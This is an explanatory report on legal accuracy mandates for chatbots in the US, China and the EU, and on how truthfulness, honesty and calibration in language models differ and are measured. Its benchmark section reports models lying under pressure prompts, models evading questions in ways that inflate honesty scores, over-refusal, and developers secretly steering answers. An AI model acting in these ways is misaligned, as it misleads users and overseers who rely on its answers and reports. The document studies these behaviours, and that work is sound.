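# Legal accuracy mandates and calibrated honesty in language models

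## What do accuracy, honesty and calibration mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, and people ask them factual questions about medicine, law, businesses and other people. Some of the answers are false, and some legislatures, government buyers and courts now impose consequences for false answers. In this report, "accuracy mandate" means any law, official rule, contract term or liability that does so.

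Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, tend to ask instead that a model state what it believes, with the confidence its evidence supports, and admit what it does not know. A model that did this perfectly would still sometimes make false statements. A model can also give a true answer without good grounds, which would not violate any accuracy mandate.

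### How a model comes to be wrong

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. Training sets the numbers that determine these probabilities, first by having the model predict huge collections of text and later by using examples of good answers and ratings. This procedure doesn't require the model to look up facts, although many current products let it search the web before it replies.

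Suppose someone asks a language model for the birth year of a little-known chemist, whom the training text may have mentioned once or never. The model still assigns probabilities to possible years, perhaps 20% to 1951, 15% to 1948, and the rest spread over other years. It then samples a year from these probabilities and states it as fluently as it would state Einstein's birth year. Researchers call this kind of fluent, unfounded output a hallucination. It is an error but not a lie, because the model had no correct year to conceal.

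A model's token probabilities are only a rough guide to how confident it is in a claim. The model splits probability between different wordings of the same claim, such as "She was born in 1951" and "Her birth year was 1951", so a word can be improbable merely because another phrasing is more common. Confidence in a claim therefore has to be estimated in another way, for example by asking the model how confident it is or by repeating the question and counting how often it gives the same answer.

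### Truth and belief

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave the standard account of the difference between being truthful and being honest. They defined three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

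Truth and belief can combine in four ways, which a question about the capital of Australia is enough to illustrate.

| | The model believes its statement | The model disbelieves its statement |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | Truthful and honest. The model holds that the capital is Canberra and answers "Canberra". | Truthful by accident, and dishonest. The model holds that the capital is Sydney and answers "Canberra" in order to mislead. |
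| **The statement is false** | An honest mistake. The model holds that the capital is Sydney and answers "Sydney". | A lie. The model holds that the capital is Canberra and answers "Sydney". |

An accuracy mandate that turns only on the output separates the rows of this table. A test of honesty separates the columns.

By these definitions, a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. A truthful system can be dishonest, as the top right cell shows, but only if it is both mistaken and deceptive, and Evans and colleagues expect a fully truthful system to be honest almost always. They also point out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements satisfies all three definitions. To be useful, a model must also state the true answer when asked.

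Researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to believe something. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing the beliefs that best predict a system's behaviour where it acts competently, and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. They doubted that the models of 2021 had any beliefs in this sense, which is one reason they proposed basing public standards on truthfulness rather than honesty. An outsider can check a statement against the world without examining the model's internals. Another reason is what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and stating some convenient falsehood, the easiest way for a system to get both rewards is to come to believe the falsehood.

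Yet they could not use truth alone as the standard either, because nobody knows every truth. They settled on "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. On their account, even a statement that is more likely true than not can be unacceptable if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves.

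### Calibration

Belief in the table above is all or nothing, and a model's grounds for a claim seldom are. Calibration handles degrees of confidence. A model is calibrated when, for every level of confidence p,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p.

A calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence. An overconfident model is correct on fewer of them, and an underconfident model on more. Ten answers are too few to test this, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Testers therefore gather hundreds or thousands of answers, group them by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average size of the gaps between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

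Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and it differs from calibration. A model that answers 100 questions on the history of small villages with 20% confidence in each answer, and gets 20 right, is calibrated even though it is wrong 80 times. A model that gets 90 of 100 school geography questions right with 60% confidence in each answer is accurate but badly calibrated. Calibration does not guarantee usefulness either, because a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right with 70% confidence in each answer is perfectly calibrated, yet a reader cannot tell which 30 answers to distrust. Proper scoring rules, which give a model its best expected score when it reports its real confidence, reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely errors from likely successes.

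A model can be honest about its confidence without being calibrated. If its internal estimate is 90% and it reports 90%, it is honest even if such answers are correct only 60% of the time. Calibrated honesty requires the report to match the estimate and the estimate to match the success rate. Evans and colleagues included being "well-calibrated, self-aware, and open about the limits" of one's knowledge in what they called broad truthfulness, along with not misleading people with true statements. They wanted AI systems to have all of these qualities but thought the full set too vague to enforce.

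### Declining, hedging and warning

A model has several alternatives to flat assertion. Imagine that someone asks for the maximum dose of a medicine.

- **Abstention** is declining because the model does not know: "I don't know the limit for this drug."
- **A safety refusal** is declining because the answer might help someone to do harm. The model may have the correct figure at 99% confidence.
- **A hedge** consists of words inside the answer that lower the confidence of a particular claim: "I think the limit is four tablets a day, but check the leaflet."
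- **A disclaimer** is a general warning attached to every answer, such as a line under the chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes. The same line stands under right answers and wrong ones, so it cannot help a reader to tell them apart.

Over-refusal means declining questions the model could have answered usefully, whether the stated reason is ignorance or safety. Engineers use selective answering to make a model abstain only when it should. The model answers if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds a set threshold, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Raising the threshold usually reduces both errors and coverage.

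### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, requires both accuracy and honesty. In the October 2025 version, the assistant "should ensure that all factual claims about the world are correct". When it is not confident enough to do so, it should use a tool to find more information, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer. It should also leave out uncertain details that the reply does not need. A separate rule forbids lying, which for OpenAI includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The assistant should also volunteer facts about its own knowledge, confidence and actions that a reasonable user would find surprising or consequential.

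Under the guidance on uncertainty, the assistant should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and more explicitly as the stakes rise. One of the worked examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a standard formula computes from a piece of text. Many programming tutorials print the hash of the word "hello", so the assistant should just give it, and adding "if I remember correctly" counts as a minor flaw. But if the user wants the hash of "gremlin", the assistant should say that it is not sure and that the user should run a dedicated tool. Giving a wrong hash with "I believe" breaks the guideline, and giving one without any qualification is worse.

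By default, the assistant should express doubt in everyday language rather than percentages. This makes conversation more natural but calibration harder to check, because "I think" doesn't correspond to a specific probability.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, so it can't determine how sure a model must be before it answers. A model should guess often if a confident error is only slightly worse than no answer, but seldom if it is a hundred times worse. The ranking also doesn't consider whether the model had good grounds for its answer, so a lucky guess stated as fact counts as the best outcome.

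The honesty rule is a default that an explicit instruction can override. For example, a company builds a chatbot named Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructs it to deflect questions about the underlying model. OpenAI counts "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as a compliant reply, but warns that companies who use its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. The assistant may also have to respond as though it did not have certain confidential or dangerous information. In such cases an apparent abstention is a false statement about what the model knows, so a tester who counts every "I don't know" as honest will misjudge some of them.

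The document describes a goal, and OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it does not claim its models already meet it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published the same month, presented tests of how well the models follow the document. The text has changed since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision of August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

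Anthropic tests models for honesty before releasing them, and its *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, the technical report on a model from early 2026, lists honesty assessments among the safety evaluations. One such test uses questions based on a false premise and records whether the model points it out. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, gives success rates of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5.

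### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Developers have often offered tests of knowledge as evidence of honesty. One example is TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, observes that a model can score perfectly on such a test and still be willing to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to distinguish honesty from knowledge. The test, whose name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, comes from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

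The full set has 1,500 examples, of which the researchers published 1,000 and held back 500. Each concerns a proposition they know to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which a falsehood would serve some other aim. It might ask for a press statement, for invented statistics, or for the rest of a draft that already contains false claims.
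2. In separate conversations they ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. A second language model reads every reply and extracts the position it takes on the proposition. A program then compares the positions. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts is an inaccuracy.

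The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automated judging, and the two agreed on 86.4% of them. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

These are the results for five of the models, all in use by early 2025. The "neither" column is the remainder after subtracting honest replies and lies. It includes evasions, refusals and cases without a belief.

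| Model | Honest (%) | Lied (%) | Neither (%) | Accurate beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

GPT-4o held correct beliefs on nearly 80% of the propositions and contradicted its belief on more than 40%. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest share of honest replies of any model tested, did so on 42.1%.

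Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the benchmark's honesty score. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can also score well by evading questions or by having no belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got the best score in the study, 86.9%, although it was openly honest in only 13.9% of cases. When the researchers removed the cases without a belief, the negative correlation weakened, and on the ten-run measure it disappeared. The evidence supports the claim that larger models were no more honest than small ones, but only weakly supports the claim that they were less honest.

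*The MASK Benchmark* counts lies of omission as evasion and would score a model that evaded every question as lying 0% of the time, as its makers confirmed in a forum discussion. A model that has learned to say as little as possible would therefore do well on both the benchmark and accuracy mandates.

One can also object to the word "lie", because in some examples a user asks for disinformation and the model writes it, which looks more like obeying a bad request than deceiving the person who made it. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and role-play, and chose situations where the text could plausibly mislead somebody. But they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it in each reply.

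Later MASK scores are much higher, at least for one developer. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives 91.7% for Opus 4.7. If these rates are again 100% minus the share of lies, they should be compared with 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not the 47.6% in the table. The improvement is large either way, but it is unclear from the rates how much of it came from frank answers and how much from evasion. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, the preview of an independent project, notes that few developers have published MASK results for newer models. Whether honesty still fails to improve with scale is therefore an open question.

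### One question, four replies

MASK detects when a model's statements contradict its beliefs, but not when the model presents a weak guess as fact. The second fault is more likely when the question is about a little-documented person.

Suppose someone asks a language model where Ruth Pellow, a fictional bridge engineer, earned her doctorate. A staff directory lists the correct answer, Leeds. The model's training text contained almost nothing about her, and its confidence is 20% for Manchester, 15% for Leeds and small amounts for dozens of other universities.

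| Reply | Test of truth | Test of calibrated honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "She took her doctorate at Manchester." | Fails | Fails: the model presents as fact a claim it holds at 20% |
| "Possibly Manchester, but that is little more than a guess." | Fails, if the grader marks the university named | Passes |
| "I don't know." | Contains no false claim about her, but earns no credit as an answer | Passes |
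| "She took her doctorate at Leeds." | Passes | Fails: the model presents as fact a claim it holds at 15% |

The hedged error and the lucky guess each pass one test and fail the other. In other cases, the result depends largely on how the grader applies the test of truth. Taken literally, "possibly Manchester" is a fair report of the model's evidence, so a lenient grader could accept it. "I don't know" gets a perfect score if the grader counts false statements, but does no better than a wrong answer if the grader counts correct ones.

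A test that treats belief as all-or-nothing would probably miss the fault in both confident replies. If a tester following the MASK procedure asked the model a neutral question several times, the model would name different universities, and the tester would record no belief and therefore no lie.

A grader can fill in the truth column by checking the reply against the staff directory. The honesty column requires evidence of the model's confidence, which a single reply doesn't provide, because "Leeds" reads the same whether the model had solid grounds or picked the name at random. The grader would have to ask the question many times, or collect several hundred equally confident answers about obscure people and count how many are correct.

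## Which official rules require AI answers to be true?

Few official rules make a false answer a breach in itself. The US government requires by contract that the models it buys be truthful, but enforces this mostly through paperwork and repairs. A proposed policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, concerns companies that secretly steer a model away from accuracy. China's internet regulator drafted a duty to generate true content and then dropped it. European data-protection law comes closest to requiring true answers, but covers only statements about people. People also sue over false answers.

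### What the US government requires of the models it buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It sets two conditions for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritize objectivity, scientific inquiry and historical accuracy, and it "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily find them.

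The truth-seeking principle therefore combines a demand for truth with something close to a demand for calibrated honesty. But its wording on uncertainty refers to the state of the available evidence, not to the model's own information. Reliable information about Ruth Pellow's doctorate exists in a staff directory that was not in the model's training data. Read literally, the order would not require the model to disclose that its answer was a guess, and a correct guess of "Leeds" would satisfy the requirement to be truthful.

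The order binds agencies, and it applies to a developer only if the developer sells to them, directly or through a reseller. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, contains the instructions for carrying out the order. Russell Vought issued it on December 11, 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending. It covers any language model that an agency buys, however the agency uses it, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. Every new solicitation or order must include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report outputs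 that violate the principles. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

Under Vought's memo, an agency must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about outputs. An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the developer did in training to make outputs factual. It can also ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), especially any instructions on questions where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Other optional requests include scores on tests of honesty and accuracy, and the types of output that the vendor's safety filters restrict. An agency could learn a good deal about hedging and refusal this way, but the memo doesn't limit either one or set a minimum rate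 of correct answers.

The consequences of a breach are also gradual, because the vendor first gets a chance to correct any problem the agency identifies. Agencies should mark the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 8, 2026), a letter to the department's purchasing officials, gives an example of the resulting contract terms. Its standard clause is for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of what the department buys. The clause also applies to subcontractors, but not, for now, to the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's facilities.

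The clause defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual output, such as curated data, suitable benchmarks and safeguards against fabricated content, but not that the output is true. If the government reports "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies in uses relevant to its work, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense. If the contractor materially fails to comply, the department can send a written notice and set a deadline for fixing the failure. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or pursue other remedies, including termination.

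In the letter's definitions, the Department of Energy repeats the White House requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, but the contract clause instead requires the contractor to document the domains in which the system is less reliable and warn users about them. Such a warning is an unusually specific disclaimer, and a contractor could comply without training the model to hedge doubtful answers.

The letter also directs officials to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in their solicitations. Officials can decide for themselves whether an answer of "I don't know" counts as a failure.

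### The FTC's case against hidden steering

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it applies to companies whether or not they sell to the government. In December 2025, Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI output. The FTC responded on July 1, 2026 by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

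To show deception, the FTC must establish that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to matter to the consumer's choice. Its argument about AI runs as follows:

1. AI companies have represented, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. The evidence is mostly marketing, such as xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
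2. Consumers rely on this. The FTC cites a report that they accept AI output without checking it more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that steers its system towards some other objective, which users neither requested nor would expect, makes the representation misleading unless it tells them.
4. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The commission accepts that AI systems serve several aims at once, such as accuracy, brevity and clarity, and that consumers often expect this.

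The theory does not cover ordinary errors. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that the FTC does not consider hallucinations caused by technical limits a Section 5 problem in themselves, but a company that misrepresents how often its system hallucinates may still break the law. This resembles the distinction between a lie and an honest mistake, except that the FTC looks for the hidden aim in the company rather than the model.

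It may be hard to separate errors caused by technical limits from errors caused by developers' choices. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, warned that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, so any that remained would result from design choices. A developer already makes one such choice when it decides how confident a model should be before it answers. If the developer sets that threshold low because users like quick, definite replies, the resulting errors stem partly from technical limits and partly from an undisclosed commercial objective.

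Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could avoid liability by making clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A sentence deep in the terms of service would not be enough. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026), a disclosure must plainly dispel the idea that the system aims at the most accurate answer, and must be more persistent and prominent the more it conflicts with what consumers reasonably expect. Such a notice would be another disclaimer, about the aims of the whole system rather than any particular answer.

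The proposal has little legal force of its own. The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for public comment on one. The FTC would still have to prove deception in an individual case to penalise a company. It voted 2–0 to authorise the notice and accepted comments until July 31, 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed.

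### Objections to the proposal

Much of the criticism rests on the First Amendment's protection of speech against the government. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, compares a developer's rules for its model with a social network's moderation rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as the platform's own expression, and held that the government may not correct the balance of private speech. The ACLU concludes that the FTC may not police the "ideological objectives" of a model's answers either. It does not extend this protection to all uses of AI; it considers screening job applicants to be conduct, which the government may regulate.

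In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups think nobody would accept this as consumer protection. They also argue that a future commission could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or climate science, and that the threat of enforcement can suppress speech even if the statement itself binds no one.

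Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to respond that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgment. That argument is strong when a company has made a specific claim. The FTC has acted against companies that overstated the accuracy of an AI-text detector or claimed that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF approve of those cases. The argument is weaker when the FTC infers a promise from slogans and then checks the model's answers against it. The courts have not settled how far the *Moody* decision applies to AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the use of language models in editorial choices raises an open question.

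Bilal Sayyed, a lawyer broadly sympathetic to the FTC's aim, has made some of the most detailed objections. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agrees that AI companies enjoy no exemption from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant, and that fine print cannot cure a misleading impression. He also wants the commission to keep and expand its distinction between steering and hallucination. But he thinks phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" are what the FTC's 1983 policy calls puffery, exaggeration that consumers do not take literally. He argues that the 90% figure shows at most that people rely on AI output, which they might do while expecting a system that balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone. He would require surveys or similar evidence for each company.

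The critics also find the central terms too vague. A factual question usually has an accurate answer, but Sayyed points out that requests for marriage advice or a persuasive essay have many possible good answers, none of which the FTC could establish as the "best output". He would limit the theory to things one can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources the company named. The commission concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

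The FTC's treatment of refusals is also inconsistent. In another footnote, it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed considers these exceptions sensible policy but cannot derive them from the theory of deception. An undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her objective just as much as a slanted answer does. He argues that the FTC should require disclosure in both cases or in neither, unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. Applied consistently, his version could cover a model that refuses harmless questions because its maker fears lawsuits.

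Mandatory disclosure also raises a constitutional problem. The government can generally compel businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF think this might allow it to require companies to publish system prompts and, once benchmarks are good enough, benchmark results. In their view, a company forced to declare that it puts ideology before accuracy would be making a confession rather than a factual disclosure. Sayyed suggests that the FTC could avoid this problem by promising not to act against companies that accurately describe their objectives in their own words.

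The last dispute concerns pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The FTC's example is a Colorado law, revised in May 2026, on AI in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending. The commission fears that a developer facing discrimination claims under that law would alter its model's output, and argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers would be invalid. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can displace state law, and that correcting for bias need not reduce accuracy. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Removing that effect would make the recommendations more accurate about the candidates.

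Sayyed's reply on pre-emption is simpler and convincing. The FTC accepts that disclosure prevents deception, so a company can adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law, tell its users it has done so, and comply with both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC might still argue that such state laws obstruct the federal law's purpose, because companies would struggle to disclose the adjustments fully. No court has yet ruled on either argument about this statement.

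### China's retreat from "true and accurate"

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate" and required providers to take measures against false information. This duty applied to output, and no language model provider could have met it completely. If a user reported content that violated the rules, the provider had to filter it and retrain the model within three months to prevent it from producing the content again.

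The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on August 15, 2023, and binds organisations that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers must now take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. This replaced a duty of result with a duty of effort, so a provider can comply even if its model still makes mistakes.

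The Interim Measures still ban "false and harmful information" where other laws prohibit it, in a list that also includes incitement to subvert state power, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Penalties come from existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where these contain no suitable penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the fault, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The ban might cover a false rumour about a bank, but would hardly cover the wrong birth year for an obscure chemist.

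More exact requirements appear in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Providers use it to assess their services before they register them with the regulator. It requires tests of refusal in both directions:

- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, because they invite prohibited content.
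- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer. These cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and geography, and personal characteristics such as age, sex and health.

A provider could pass the first test by blocking every question that touches on politics, so the second test limits how many ordinary questions the model can refuse. With 300 ordinary questions, a provider passes if the model refuses no more than 15. None of the other rules described here contains a numerical limit on over-refusal.

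Neither test measures factual error. A model could pass both by refusing the forbidden questions and answering all the others wrongly. A separate test checks generated content against a list of 31 risks and requires a 90% pass rate. Most of these risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of other people's rights. Inaccuracy is listed under the last heading, which covers services with special safety needs, such as medical information. TC260-003 also requires providers to take technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to scientific common sense and mainstream understanding, but it sets no separate error rate for this.

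The cap on refusals might also affect honest abstention. If testers count "I don't know" as a refusal, a model fails when it admits ignorance on more than one in twenty ordinary questions, even if its doubts are justified. The figures come from the 2024 document. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on that document and took effect on November 1, 2025.

### European data protection and false statements about people

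The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dates from 2016 and does not mention language models, but Article 5 requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purpose of the processing. People can also demand correction of false data about themselves. Fines for violating the accuracy principle can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

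The GDPR may apply if a chatbot names the wrong university for a real engineer, but it does not apply if the chatbot gives the wrong hash for the word "gremlin", because that error is not about a person.

noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has tested the principle with two complaints against OpenAI. The first, which it filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. noyb objected that the chatbot invented dates instead of telling users that it lacked the information. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the answer only by filtering out other information about the person as well. That would replace a false answer with an over-refusal.

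noyb filed the second, more serious complaint in Norway in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, and it mixed these false claims with correct details about his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. It argued that a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not remedy such a falsehood.

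The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI's European business. The commission received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025. Italy's authority had stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, partly on the grounds that the chatbot's statements about people did not always match the facts. It lifted the restriction a month later, after OpenAI offered people a way to have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI said that correcting the information was technically impossible at the time.

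OpenAI's position leads to a more basic dispute over whether the accuracy principle fits a system that generates text from probabilities. Regulators have answered in different ways:

- A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, accepted in May 2024 that ChatGPT's method of training can lead to made-up output. It nevertheless held that the accuracy principle applies, because users are likely to take the answers as fact. In its view, telling users about the limited reliability of the output is useful but does not satisfy the principle.
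- The Information Commissioner's Office in the United Kingdom, where a very similar law applies, made the requirement depend on purpose in a consultation of the same year. A tool for writing fiction need not be accurate, whereas one that summarises customer complaints must be. The office suggested that developers tell users how reliable an output is, for instance with confidence scores.
- The data-protection authority of Hamburg argued in July 2024 that a language model does not itself store personal data. People could then assert their rights over what a chatbot states about them, but not over the model's internal numbers.

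The British view leaves the most room for calibrated honesty. If a system presents "possibly Manchester" as a guess, and its purpose is to offer leads that someone will check, the statement is arguably accurate for that purpose. The task force's view leaves less room, at least for general warnings, but the task force did not decide whether a hedge on a specific claim would be more acceptable.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

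The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets an explicit accuracy requirement for high-risk AI systems, but not for chatbots in general. Under Article 15, providers must design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. These systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it factual questions.

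Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not define that level. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. For software that sorts job applications, the figure might be the share of applicants it classifies correctly. A single wrong classification is not a breach, but inadequate accuracy or a missing figure may be, and the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for many systems until as late as December 2027.

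Article 15 requires much less than the legal duty to tell the truth that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell have proposed for developers of language models. The table compares what each rule targets.

| Rule | Main target | Uncertainty | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 (US) | Falsehood and ideological intent in principle; documents and corrective action in practice | Yes: models must acknowledge it where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | No limit; agencies may ask which outputs a vendor restricts |
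| Department of Energy contract clause (US) | Process and disclosure | Only as documented limitations of the system | No |
| FTC proposal (US) | Undisclosed steering by design | No duty to express it in an answer | Exempts some safety refusals |
| Draft measures of April 2023 (China) | Falsehood | No | No |
| Interim Measures (China) | Process, plus a ban on "false and harmful" content | No | No |
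| TC260-003 (China) | Mainly prohibited content; process for factual errors | No | Yes: at least 95% of forbidden questions, at most 5% of ordinary ones |
| GDPR accuracy principle (EU) | Falsehood about people, subject to reasonable steps | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Process and disclosure for high-risk systems | Only as a declared level of accuracy | No |

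## When is a company liable for a model's false answer?

Most official rules apply whether or not a false answer has hurt anyone, but a lawsuit starts with someone harmed by a particular answer. The plaintiff may be the person or business it described, who can sue for defamation, or a user who relied on it. Companies usually respond that they warned users about mistakes, and courts have differed widely on how much those warnings matter.

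### What a defamation plaintiff must prove

Defamation means communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Suppose a chatbot tells a city official that Ruth Pellow, the fictional bridge engineer, falsified safety tests, and the city cancels her contract. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists what Pellow would have to show in Delaware: the statement was defamatory, it reached someone other than her (lawyers call this publication), it was about her, the recipient would understand it as damaging, and it injured her.

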